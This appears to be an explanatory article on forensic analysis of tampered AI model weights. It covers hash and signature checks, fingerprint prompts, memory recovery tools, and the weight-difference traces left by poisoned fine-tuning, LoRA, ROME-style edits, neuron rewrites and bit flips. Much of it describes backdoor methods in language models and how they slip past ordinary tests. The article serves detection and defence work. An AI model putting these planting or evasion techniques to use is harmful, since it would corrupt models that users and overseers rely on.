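# Forensic analysis of manipulated model weights: how tampering with a trained model is detected, and which metrics and tools are missing

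## What is forensic analysis of model weights?

Forensic analysis of model weights is the examination of a trained AI model after suspected tampering, to find out whether someone altered it and with what effect. A model consists mostly of its weights, a large file of numbers set by training that determine how the model responds to an input. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as they work, and organisations store these checkpoints, move them between machines and put them into service. Anyone who can write to a checkpoint file can change the model's behaviour without changing any program code.

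Suppose a company runs a language model that answers customers and can issue refunds. Its security team discovers that a stolen account had write access to the model store for three weeks. The model still answers sensibly, but the company has to find out whether the checkpoint changed during those weeks and, if so, which weights changed, what the change makes the model do, and who made it.

### Weights, backdoors and two ways of scoring them

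A simple mail filter might hold one weight for every word it knows, add up the weights of the words in a message, and block the message if the total is above zero. Training on mail labelled as junk or legitimate gives "prize" a weight of 2 and "meeting" a weight of −1.5, but leaves the rare word "quillwort" at 0. A company then trains the filter further on its own mail, which is called fine-tuning, and many of the weights change slightly. If an intruder then changes only the weight of "quillwort", from 0 to −10, nearly any junk message containing that word will get through. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the word that activates it is called the trigger.

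The filter sorts 960 of 1,000 ordinary messages correctly both before and after the change, because none of them contains the word "quillwort", so its clean accuracy stays at 96%. When the word is added to 200 junk messages, the original filter lets 8 through and the altered one lets 198 through. The attack success rate, meaning the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears, rises from 4% to 99%, but only someone who already knows the word can measure it.

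Language models have billions of weights, and no single weight corresponds to a word, so an examiner cannot identify tampering by reading through them. The change can also be very small. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) made Phi-2, a language model with 2.78 billion weights, produce a chosen marker text by altering about 0.0002% of them, or roughly 5,600 weights. On eight ordinary reference prompts, the altered model's most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) matched the original's at every position checked. Tanveer points out that eight prompts prove little about other inputs.

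The attack success rate also depends on when it is measured. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a research attack on image models whose backdoor needs both a trigger and later customisation by the victim. In one test, the trigger worked in 0.10% of cases before customisation, the same rate as in a clean model. After customisation it worked in close to 99%, and accuracy on everyday images did not change.

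A model file can also carry ordinary malware that runs when a program opens the file. Microsoft treats this as a problem for malware scanners, separate from behaviour stored in the weights, which involves no malicious code. Weight forensics examines the stored behaviour.

### Four questions that need different evidence

To learn whether the checkpoint changed, the company needs a record of it from before the stolen account appeared. That record can be a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. Edwards, McCullough and colleagues (2022), in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics*, describe keeping the hashes of production models offline and regularly comparing them with the models in use. Of the four questions, existing methods handle this one best. Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, paired questions about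 an AI system with the traces an investigator could use to answer them, and rated whether existing techniques suffice. They judged established methods adequate for determining whether someone replaced a model during deployment.

A hash cannot show which numbers changed. For that the examiner needs a second full set of weights to set beside the suspect one.

Determining what the change does is even harder, because the examiner must run the model or study its internal workings without knowing the trigger. According to Staeves and colleagues, determining a model's intended purpose and capabilities requires new analysis techniques. Methods for explaining a model's outputs exist, but nobody has evaluated them for forensic use, and their results are difficult to defend in court because their uncertainty has not been quantified.

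Evidence of who changed the weights is mostly found elsewhere, in access logs, account records and version histories. Investigators of ordinary malware can sometimes identify an author by the style of the source code. Edwards and colleagues note that a model file contains none of the code its programmer wrote, which leaves those techniques little to analyse. Tampering means an unauthorised change, but the file doesn't show whether a change was authorised, since an engineer's approved fine-tuning and an intruder's may consist of the same arithmetic.

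Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A backdoor the company finds may have come with the public model it downloaded a year earlier rather than through the stolen account. Edwards and colleagues work through a fictional case in which a classifier that advises on surgery suddenly starts giving bad advice, and several patients die. Someone may have replaced the model or poisoned it gradually, or it may have been malicious from the start and dormant until then. But a library update, a fault in preparing the input data, or new input features that lowered accuracy would explain the deaths equally well. A library update or a data fault can happen without changing the weights, so finding the weights intact also helps narrow down the cause.

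Based on their ratings, Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to begin with documents, audit results and version histories, and often to analyse the model itself only as a last resort, because no reliable method exists for doing so. This is sound advice on where to begin, but it will not be enough for the refund company. Logs may show that the stolen account wrote to the file, but they will not show what the file now does when a customer types the wrong phrase.

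### Where the field came from

Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, offered the first working definition of AI forensics, as the scientific and legal means of collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in systems that use AI. An investigation should establish what sequence of events led to the failure, whether malicious action caused it, who is responsible, whether anyone could have prevented it, and where it happened. They also wanted findings that would stand up in court. Under the Daubert guidelines, American judges consider whether an expert's method can be and has been tested, has a known error rate, has been published and peer reviewed, and is accepted by the relevant scientists.

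AI model forensics is the branch that deals with the model itself, as distinct from the training process, the host machine or the surrounding application. Baggili and Behzadan gave it five subfields:

- Model authentication: checking that a model is the genuine one.
- Model identification and extraction: copying the behaviour of a model whose insides are out of reach, so that an examiner can test the copy.
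- Model ballistics: identifying the tools and people that made a model, by analogy with matching a bullet to a gun.
- Model performance: recording values inside the model as it runs.
- Model malware: finding backdoors and establishing malicious intent.

*Model Forensics in AI-Native Wireless Networks* (2026) still uses this scheme and adds chain of custody, a record of who handled a model at each step. None of the original five parts is specifically about locating altered weights, although authentication, malware and ballistics correspond fairly well to the company's other three questions.

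Schneider and Breitinger (2020), in *Towards AI Forensics*, considered a different suspect, an owner who buys or builds an AI system to commit a crime with it. They reduced the investigation to whether the AI system caused the incident and why. Their example is a delivery drone altered to drop its parcel on a person. To test the idea, they trained small image classifiers in which one output class stood for "drop the parcel". They trained thirty networks on proper examples, thirty with the attacker's images in place of the proper examples of the drop class, and thirty with both kinds of image in that class.

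The overall error was 0.44 in all three groups. The error on the drop class alone exposed the replacement, at 0.99 against 0.40 in the untouched networks, but in the mixed networks it was only 0.42. Images resembling the attacker's target triggered the drop in about 57% of cases in the mixed networks and about 1% in the untouched ones. The classifiers were inaccurate, as the authors concede, and the manipulation was done through training data, not direct edits. Still, the mail filter's problem occurred here in an actual experiment, since an examiner who did not test a mixed network with the right images would have passed it.

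The drone's owner in this scenario also restores the original software after the crime. Someone who tampered with a model could likewise restore the original checkpoint in the model store, so finding a clean checkpoint today does not show that the one in service last month was clean.

Edwards and colleagues widened the definition of AI model forensics to mean examining the models left behind after an event, together with logs, source code, datasets and input samples, to reach correct conclusions about a security incident. The change from "failure" to "security incident" is useful because an investigation may be needed when nothing has failed. Staeves and colleagues criticise the 2019 wording for leaving out AI systems that hold evidence without having failed, such as one that a criminal used as a tool. A dormant backdoor is similar, because nothing fails until someone uses the trigger, yet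 the refund company plainly has something to investigate.

### What it is not

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, distinguish forensic work from related practices by three conditions: it takes place after an incident, its findings must survive outside challenge, and the investigator seldom has access to everything. An auditor may run some of the same tests with equal rigour, but does so before release to judge whether a model is fit to deploy. Staff who monitor a live service collect many of the logs an examiner will later want, but they collect them as operating data, without the custody records that would let them count as evidence.

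Separate research aims to build safeguards that survive tampering, for instance so that a language model still refuses dangerous requests after someone has fine-tuned it to comply. Such safeguards would make certain changes harder to carry out, but they would not help an examiner determine whether a given checkpoint had undergone one.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that investigators should treat forensic results as indicators, not automatic proof of cause, even when they have full access to a model's internals and can compare its weights with a known good copy. They also insist that investigators keep open throughout the hypothesis that the model worked as built and did harm without any attack.

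### What the examiner can compare with

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by whether the investigator can access the system's internals, only its logs and surrounding software, or only its inputs and outputs. In weight forensics, the examiner has the suspect weights by definition, so cases differ in what the examiner can compare them with.

In the best case, the company has kept a trusted original, which is an authenticated copy of the same checkpoint. Backups and version histories are the obvious places to look for one. The examiner subtracts one copy from the other, matrix by matrix (a matrix is a table of weights), to get the weight difference. If nobody has altered the model and both copies use the same number format, every entry in the difference is zero. The trusted original is only as reliable as the company's evidence that it is genuine. Tanveer makes this point about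 checksums, noting that one delivered with a malicious file will match that file.

Often only the public base model is available for comparison, for example when a company has fine-tuned an open model on its own support conversations and kept no clean copy of the result. The examiner can still subtract the base model's weights from the suspect model's, but the difference contains the company's legitimate fine-tuning along with any tampering, and the examiner has to separate them. Microsoft researchers who planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network, believe this is feasible. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), Microsoft's threat intelligence team recommends comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model, because ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly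 while implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places. This pattern is only a tendency, and it describes one kind of edit.

Edwards and colleagues warn that an examiner may lack earlier versions of the model, its training data and its source code. That leaves the suspect weights and the model's behaviour when it is run, and Tanveer holds that structural and behavioural signals can still be informative. His scanner can work without a reference model. On the 22 models in its development set, it labelled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored, but it labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious". Such a tool can help an investigator gather leads, but it cannot establish that a model is clean. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires the original weights.

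### Has it happened?

A limited search of news from 2025 and 2026 found no publicly confirmed case of malicious changes to a deployed model's weights. The search did not follow up reports of sabotaged training runs or break-ins at model-hosting sites, so it cannot rule out such a case. In 2020, Schneider and Breitinger knew of no publicly disclosed AI system that was malicious by design. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use one specific method, its ten-neuron technique.

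Demonstrations of model tampering are common and easy to mistake for real attacks. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, got an open model to write code that would let an attacker run commands on the user's machine. She used ten poisoned training examples and spent about an hour and less than $100. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, states that model tampering "has already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a model altered to output false claims and uploaded to a public hub, which AISLE itself describes as a demonstration.

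The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that none exist. A well-made backdoor passes ordinary tests, and a company that never compares its checkpoints will have nothing to report. A more practical problem for examiners is that detection methods have been tested on models that researchers altered, sometimes the same researchers who built the detector. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, objected that Microsoft's proposal to let AI agents audit weights came without operational detection rates or false-positive rates (the share of untampered models that a test wrongly flags). He argued that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner will catch an attacker who designs around it. A court applying the Daubert guidelines would also ask for these rates.

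## Can a file check show that weights were changed?

A file check can show almost beyond doubt that a checkpoint changed, provided someone recorded its hash beforehand and kept the record where the intruder could not alter it. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, computes a 64-character hash from a file, and the same bytes always give the same hash. If an intruder changes the weight of "quillwort" in the mail filter from 0 to −10, the new hash will look nothing like the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

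The digest changes as completely after an edit to one weight as after a month of retraining, so a mismatch doesn't show how large the change was or what it does. If the digests match, every weight in the file is the same as when the company made its record.

### What a signature adds

An intruder who can overwrite a checkpoint can often overwrite a digest stored next to it. Digital signatures address this. The signer computes a signature over the digest using a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed that digest. An intruder without the private key can still replace the model, but cannot produce a valid signature for the replacement.

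A model usually consists of several files, so signing each one separately would be clumsy. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signing all of them together. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works as follows:

1. The signing program computes a digest for every file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
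2. It puts these digests into one list, the manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature as a separate file, which leaves the model itself untouched.
4. The recipient's program checks the signature, recomputes the digest of each file on disk, and compares it with the manifest.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) adds that very large files can have a separate digest for each portion. A failed check may therefore show which file or portion changed.

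If a private key leaks, a thief can use it to sign malicious files. Sigstore, an open-source signing framework, reduces this risk with short-lived certificates. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, explains that signers prove who they are through an existing login, and Sigstore records their identities and signatures in a log that others consult during verification. The log gives investigators a record of who signed what, kept outside the company's own systems.

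The meaning of a signature depends on the statement the signer attached to it. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of claim: that a model has a certain digest, that a certain process produced it from certain inputs, and that it has some property, such as a benchmark score. Each claim is only as reliable as the person or organisation making it, and a signature is valid even if the developer unknowingly signed a backdoored model.

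Adoption of model signing is recent and uneven. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced version 1.0 of the signing software in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (2025). According to the Coalition for Secure AI, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite language models. OpenSSF cites Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, as an example to other platforms for its use of Sigstore. A search found no figure for the share of models on public hubs that are signed.

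These signatures cover the model as its publisher released it. Once the refund company fine-tunes a signed base model, the publisher's signature no longer matches the weights, and the company has to sign the new weights itself. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends linking the two signatures so that people can later trace the model's lineage.

### When the check settles the matter, and when it fails

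Suppose the refund company signed its fine-tuned checkpoint the day it went into service, with a key that the stolen account could not use. If the signature still verifies, the file in the model store contains the weights the company signed, and investigators can concentrate on other causes. If verification fails, the files differ from the signed ones, but an incomplete download can cause this as well as an attack. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to check, before verifying, that the weight files have downloaded and that nobody has added, removed or modified anything in the folder.

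The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verifying a model immediately before loading it into memory. This also helps detect tampering by an intruder who later restores the original file. A company that runs this check every time its server starts and keeps the results can show which file the server loaded on which day.

If the company kept no authenticated digest, hashing the file now only records its present state. The company can compute a digest from an old backup, but it must then show that the intruder had no access to that backup. The public key used to check a signature also needs a reliable source. NVIDIA has users download the certificate containing its key from the same catalogue service that supplies the model and the signature. Someone who controlled that service could in principle replace all three, so an examiner should preferably get the certificate elsewhere or use a copy saved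 before the incident.

The check also fails if the tampering came before the signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) says signing confirms that a model "is exactly what was intended by its creators", but this is true only if the creators signed the model they meant to sign. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing at both points. Comparing the two digests would then reveal a change made in between, provided the file format stayed the same. The comparison would not reveal poisoned training data, because the malicious behaviour would already be present when training ends.

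A file's digest can also change through legitimate conversion, without any tampering. IBM's *gguf* repository contains an automated process that converts Granite models from the safetensors file format to GGUF and produces quantised versions, which store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A conversion like this can change almost every byte, so the original's digest can't be used to check the result. An examiner could repeat the documented conversion on the signed original and compare digests, but this works only if the conversion produces identical bytes each time. Otherwise, the examiner has to compare the weights themselves and allow for rounding.

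Finally, the weights in use may differ from those in the file. A server loads a checkpoint into memory to run it, so an attacker can change the copy in memory, for instance by flipping individual bits, and leave the file intact. Some models also keep learning after deployment and may never write the new weights back to the original file. In both cases, the file passes every check even though the running model has different weights.

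### Checking a model by asking it questions

A model's owner can prepare for this by choosing inputs whose answers are likely to change if the weights do. In the mail filter, the owner might write a message whose word weights add up to 0.02, so that the filter only just blocks it. If anyone lowers the weight of one of its words by more than 0.02, the message gets through. The owner records the expected answer and sends the message again later, without needing to see the weights. A message that does not contain "quillwort" would still miss the earlier backdoor. In a deep network, each answer depends on many weights, so a few well-chosen inputs can cover much more of the model.

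Researchers call such inputs fingerprint samples. *SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to image classifiers that return only a label. It places its samples near steep parts of the boundary between labels, where a small change to the input quickly changes the classifier's internal scores and can switch the label, and spreads them out to test different parts of the boundary. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a single sample placed where ten classes meet detected a backdoor in 93.3% of trials and light fine-tuning of the last layer in 91.4%. Sensitive-sample fingerprinting, a method from 2019, detected them in 67.1% and 35.4% of trials, respectively. But SDBF also flagged the model in 94.7% of trials when the only change was quantisation.

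Language models are harder to check this way because they generate each token partly at random, so an intact model may give different answers to the same question. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, record every token the original model is likely to produce at chosen positions in its answer. A token outside this set counts as evidence of tampering. With five samples, their method detected fine-tuning, compression and backdoors in at least 99.2% of trials.

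Hu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *RESF*, treat the problem as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the weights still have their original values θ₀, and the alternative is that they have become θ₀ + Δ. The owner wants a prompt x for which the two sets of weights give very different probabilities for the next token. For a small change, that difference is approximately

½ Δᵀ F(x) Δ,

where F(x), the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the token probabilities respond to each weight. The owner does not know Δ in advance, and F(x) is far too large to compute for a language model. RESF therefore uses a cheaper quantity. Entropy, H(x), measures how unpredictable the next token is, and its gradient shows how quickly that unpredictability changes as the weights change. The size of this gradient, S(x), gives a lower bound on the overall strength of F(x). RESF searches for prompts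 that maximise

J(x) = S(x) − λH(x),

where λ sets the balance between the two terms. A good prompt has a nearly certain answer in the original model, which keeps false alarms down, and the answer becomes less certain soon after the weights move.

To check a model, the examiner sends it the same prompt up to 100 times. RESF flags the model if a token outside the recorded list appears too early, or if the frequencies of the recorded tokens do not fit the original model at any plausible temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens).

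Hu and colleagues tested five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. A single prompt detected 32% to 93% of changes, and the lowest rate was for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. With five prompts, the detection rate was at least 96% for every change tested. False alarms on intact models also fell, from 0.24% to 1.52% of trials with one prompt to between 0.01% and 0.54% with five. This is odd because, if one alarm out of five were enough to flag a model, using more prompts would give an intact model more chances to be wrongly flagged. An examiner who cites these figures in court therefore needs to know exactly how the five results were combined into one verdict.

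The test detects change of any kind. On Llama 3 8B, with one prompt, it flagged ordinary full fine-tuning in 81.82% of trials and full fine-tuning on poisoned data in 75.76%. A refund company that had updated the model itself couldn't tell from the alarm whether someone had also tampered with it.

The owner must also generate the prompts from the original weights in advance. Generating 100 prompts for a model with 7 billion weights took about eight hours on two NVIDIA H20 processors. The prompts look like gibberish, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest provider could spot and filter them. They reduced this problem by embedding the prompts in natural text. A company that holds both the original and the suspect file can compare them directly, which is simpler and more certain. Queries are most useful to a customer who can reach the model only through a cloud service.

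### Recovering weights from a running system

If the weights in use may differ from the file, or nobody will hand over the file, an investigator can try to recover the weights from the running machine. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes AiP, a tool built to do this using memory images, which are copies of everything in a computer's memory at one moment.

Weights usually sit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) as long runs of numbers, with no markers between matrices. AiP therefore starts in main memory, where it finds the software object that represents the model. It traces the object's structure down to the individual layers and reads the expected shape and size of each block of weights. Then it searches main and GPU memory for blocks that fit, discards corrupt ones, and rebuilds the model on the investigator's machine.

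AiP recovered all 30 models in the evaluation without error. They included image and text classifiers built with several versions of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two standard frameworks. The largest had about 94 million weights, roughly a thirtieth as many as Phi-2, the small language model that Tanveer altered.

Oygenblik and colleagues tested how much recovering the weights helps by simulating a self-driving car whose traffic-sign classifier kept learning on the road while an attacker slowly fed it poisoned images. The investigators had the original model, but it was out of date. One tested the car's classifier from outside with AEVA, a black-box method, and found no backdoor in any of the poisoned models. The other recovered the weights with AiP and applied Neural Cleanse, which uses the model's internals. Neural Cleanse identified the affected sign class in every poisoned model, although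 in four of them it also flagged a class that had no backdoor. AEVA took between 41 and 58 hours per model, while Neural Cleanse took about an hour and a half, plus up to six hours to recover the weights. The comparison shows how much an investigator may lose by not having the weights, but it covers only one black-box method and two network designs, so it does not show that outside testing always fails.

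If a model's developer wrote custom layers, an investigator needs both the recovered weights and the code for those layers to run it. *Achieving Zen*, a paper by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes a second tool, ZEN, for this problem. ZEN uses the fact that most proprietary models are modified versions of public ones.

ZEN recovers the weights and program code from a memory image and keeps only the code that implements the model's layers. It compares the result with a library of public base models and picks the closest match. It then identifies the code that the developer added or changed and applies those changes to a public copy of the base model. The investigator can run the resulting model and examine its internals.

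Their worked example is a drone whose makers had encrypted its vision model on disk. The memory image contained 59,054 functions, of which ZEN identified 342 as belonging to the model. It recovered 9.3 million weights in 34 layers and matched the model to YOLOv5, a public object detector, with a similarity score of 0.94. The developers had added nine code classes and eight functions and changed three other functions. With these changes applied, the model ran, and the researchers' attacks on it with altered images succeeded 82.3% of the time. Across 21 models, including Llama 3 and YOLOv10, ZEN identified the correct base model every time, even when developers had customised as much as 83.3% of a model.

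In a tampering case, the examiner can also compare the recovered weights with the identified base model. If the company has a signed checkpoint, comparing it with the weights recovered from memory would reveal a change made only in memory.

Both tools require physical or administrative access to the machine and a memory image that nobody has tampered with. ZEN also relies on the system being written in Python on a common framework, and hardware that encrypts memory could block it. Both evaluations used systems that the researchers had set up themselves. A cloud customer could not use either tool, because they cannot copy the provider's memory.

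### What the investigator can reach

Dehghantanha and Homayoun build their process model around this difference in access. They divide an investigation into four phases and describe what investigators can achieve in each with full access (white-box), deployment records (grey-box) or only inputs and outputs (black-box).

| Phase | White-box | Grey-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Weights, checkpoints, training data and settings, logs | Logs, prompts, document stores, records of actions taken | Inputs, outputs and timing |
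| Preservation | Hash and sign weights and datasets; record lineage | Freeze copies of stores, logs and configuration | Keep transcripts, times and the reported model version |
| Analysis | Compare weights, trace training data, test for backdoors | Match up logs and replay inputs on the parts within reach | Probe behaviour or build a substitute model |
| Reporting | Detailed account of the cause | Partial reconstruction, stated as probabilities | Low-confidence findings about behaviour |

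In an invented case that illustrates the model, an AI assistant at a financial advisory firm begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that supplied the AI model has full access and traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning data with high confidence. The advisory firm has the logs and can show that a corrupted document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The regulator can demonstrate the harm but cannot tell whether it came from the weights or from the inputs. The supplier is best placed to explain the incident but also has the most to lose from the explanation.

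AiP and ZEN can move an investigator only part of the way from the right or middle of this table towards the left, because memory contains the weights but usually not the data used to train them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun present the process model as a starting point, and nobody has yet tested it on a set of real investigations.

### Keeping weights as evidence

Chain of custody for a stored checkpoint works much as it does for any other digital file. The investigator hashes the checkpoint on acquisition, stores it where nobody can alter it, and logs every transfer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend also signing the weights and recording where the model came from. Examination can create new files, for instance when an analyst converts the checkpoint to a format that a testing tool accepts. Each converted copy has its own hash, so the custody record should state which file it came from and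 what software produced it.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank AI evidence by how quickly it disappears, with GPU memory first, logs in the middle, and stored weights and training data last. If the weights were altered only in memory and the refund company's staff respond to the alarm by restarting the server, they will erase the only copy of the altered model and load the intact file again. They should therefore take the memory image first, if they can, and hash the stored checkpoint afterwards.

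Investigators still have to tie even a well-preserved checkpoint to the incident. They lack what Dehghantanha and Homayoun call model-version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped record that connects an observed output to the exact model version, configuration and retrieved documents that produced it. In their example, the supplier has already updated the model, and the regulator has only transcripts and a reported version number from the time of the harm. The refund company could have the same problem with its own server. It may be able to prove that a checkpoint contains a backdoor but have no record showing that this checkpoint approved the disputed refunds.

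## What traces do different kinds of tampering leave?

If the refund company has a trusted original, it can subtract the original's weights from the suspect model's and examine the difference, which depends on how the intruder changed the model. Further training on poisoned data shifts nearly every weight slightly, while a direct edit may change a few thousand weights in one or two matrices and leave billions untouched. An examiner records how many weights changed and where they are in the model. The examiner also measures the rank of the difference in each matrix, which is low when the changes follow a simple pattern.

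### Low-rank changes

Suppose the subtraction gives this difference for a matrix with three rows and three columns:

```
2   4   6
1   2   3
3   6   9
```

All nine weights changed, yet every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3). Anyone who knows that row and the three multipliers, 2, 1 and 3, can rebuild the whole table, so the difference has rank 1. Another edit might leave this difference:

```
5   0   0
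0   4   0
0   0   3
```

Only three weights changed, but no row of this table can be built from the other two, so its rank is 3, the highest possible for a matrix of this size. The number of changed weights and the rank therefore measure different things.

In a language model, a rank-one change to a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns can alter all of its roughly 16.8 million weights, although 8,192 numbers describe the change completely. A change confined to a few rows is also low-rank, because its rank cannot exceed the number of rows changed. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits any matrix into patterns and orders them by size. Because rounding adds slight noise when someone saves the weights, an examiner usually checks how much of the difference a few of these patterns account for.

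### Fine-tuning on poisoned data

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) changed the same small language model in several ways and counted the altered weights each time. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, has about 494 million weights and was used to sort news articles into four categories. The backdoor made it label any article containing a chosen word as sport.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on clean news articles, which changed more than 99.99% of its weights. They then trained that version on poisoned articles, which changed 99.84% of the weights. The backdoor worked on all 1,710 triggered test articles, and accuracy on ordinary articles fell from 94.79% to 94.02%. An examiner could not distinguish the poisoned training from the clean training by the share of weights changed alone.

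LoRA, the light form of fine-tuning, leaves a more regular trace. It adds to a weight matrix the product of two thin matrices,

ΔW = BA,

where B has only r columns and A only r rows. The difference ΔW may touch every weight in the matrix, but its rank is at most r, and developers usually set r to a small number.

Tanveer used LoRA with r = 16 to make two altered versions of Llama-3.2-3B, one with a backdoor and one with a harmless adaptation. In each version, 196 weight tensors changed, which together hold 87.7% of the model's weights. The comparison covers only one model of each kind, and the harmless one was trained on about half as many examples. Even so, ordinary LoRA training produces a low-rank difference spread across the model, so such a difference is not by itself a sign of malice.

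### Editing stored facts

Other methods, called closed-form edits, calculate the new weights from a formula, without a training run. The best known is ROME, which changes one fact stored in a language model, such as a landmark's city. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes ROME as a rank-one change to weights in the model's middle feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A successor, MEMIT, can change thousands of facts at once.

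A single ROME edit may change most of the weights in one matrix while leaving every other matrix identical to the original. Within that matrix, one pattern accounts for the whole difference. When Tanveer planted a backdoor in GPT-2, an older language model, the largest pattern accounted for the entire change. His edit was modelled on ROME and on BadEdit, which adapts fact editing to backdoors.

Ordinary tests can miss such edits. PoisonGPT, the altered model that AISLE cites, is the language model GPT-J-6B with a rank-one edit, and Zeng and colleagues report that it kept its normal performance on standard benchmarks. They also report that edits spread over several layers lose exact control of the output as the intended text gets longer. This makes the approach better suited to planting a false fact than a long command.

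### Edits to a few rows or neurons

Tanveer counted 6,092 weights that differ between his altered Phi-2 and the original. They are in the embedding matrix, which turns each token into numbers, and the output matrix, which scores each possible next token. Three rows stand out. An embedding row belongs to a single token, so changing it affects only text that contains that token, much as the weight of "quillwort" affected only mail containing the word.

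Tanveer also compared the two versions' full next-token probabilities on the eight reference prompts, where their most likely next tokens always matched. The mean divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical, was 0.000015. Two copies of GPT-2 that he fine-tuned on the same text, changing only the random seed, diverged about 3,770 times as much. He offers that comparison only as context because it involves a different model.

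Tanveer is right to be cautious about a test of eight prompts. If the edited model misbehaved on one ordinary prompt in ten, eight randomly chosen prompts would all look normal about 43% of the time. Eight normal results would rule out only failure rates above roughly 31%, with 95% confidence. Tanveer's result is even harder to generalise because his prompts were a fixed set rather than a random sample. He also compared the two versions' predictions at each position in the prompts, not the complete answers they would write.

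Phi-2 was also the exception among the six edited models he compared this way. The other five all exceeded his limit for acceptable drift on at least one prompt, and three of those five did not produce the target text.

| Edited model | Mean divergence | Top-token agreement | Produced the target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.000015 | 100% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 0.0025 | 98.2% | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.124 | 90.8% | No |
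| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.133 | 87.3% | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.224 | 83.6% | No |
| Phi-4-mini | 4.678 | 80% | Yes |

The crude edit to Phi-4-mini wrecked the model. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, rose from about 33 to nearly 10,900 on the reference prompts, and almost any routine test would have caught that. The edit to Phi-2 succeeded, but only at producing a short marker. Tanveer could not get Phi-2 to produce a longer, structured request in 10,000 steps.

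Zeng and colleagues got longer outputs from a similarly small change. Their method, Lazarus, is the ten-neuron technique that Microsoft described to the press. It rewrites neurons that are almost inactive on ordinary text, so that each rewritten neuron pushes the model towards one token of the attacker's command. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model for operating a computer's command line, they edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last feed-forward layer. The command appeared in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the ordinary ones. The method was less reliable on the larger Qwen3.6-27B, where the success rate was 51% or 83.7%, depending on how much data they used to fit the edit. The edited Qwen model scored close to the original on a mathematics benchmark and a command-line benchmark.

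Each neuron in a gated MLP layer has three lists of weights, two that control when it responds and one that controls what it adds to the model's calculations. Editing seven neurons therefore changes at most seven rows or columns in each of the layer's three matrices, so the difference between the original and edited versions of each matrix has a rank of at most seven.

### Flipped memory bits

A computer stores each weight as a string of bits, and flipping one bit can change the weight slightly or enormously. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the lowest bit of the weight 0.5 gives about 0.5005, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives 32,768. Attackers can cause such flips in some memory chips by rapidly accessing neighbouring cells, a technique called Rowhammer.

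Each flipped bit changes at most one weight. If the flips land in different rows and columns, the difference looks like the second small matrix above, with very few changes and no shared pattern. A test only for low-rank changes spread across a matrix could therefore miss them. The altered weights may be anywhere in the model, and only a copy of the running memory will show them.

Whether ordinary tests reveal a bit-flip attack depends on which bits the attacker flips. An early attack on image classifiers, by Rakin, He and Fan in 2019, was designed to destroy the network's accuracy, which any user would notice. An attacker who chose bits more selectively could in principle leave most answers unchanged. Tanveer excluded bit-flip attacks from his experiments, and Wang and Zeng, with their colleagues, also studied changes to stored weights, so their measurements don't apply here. Bits in memory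 also flip by accident, so a single flipped bit with no apparent purpose is weak evidence of an attack.

### Edits made by language-model agents

Until recently, nearly all of these changes required a training run or a specialised editing method. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his collaborators described an alternative they called weight-space programming in a blog post on 2 November 2026. A general-purpose language model receives a plain-language instruction, inspects another model's weights, and edits them directly.

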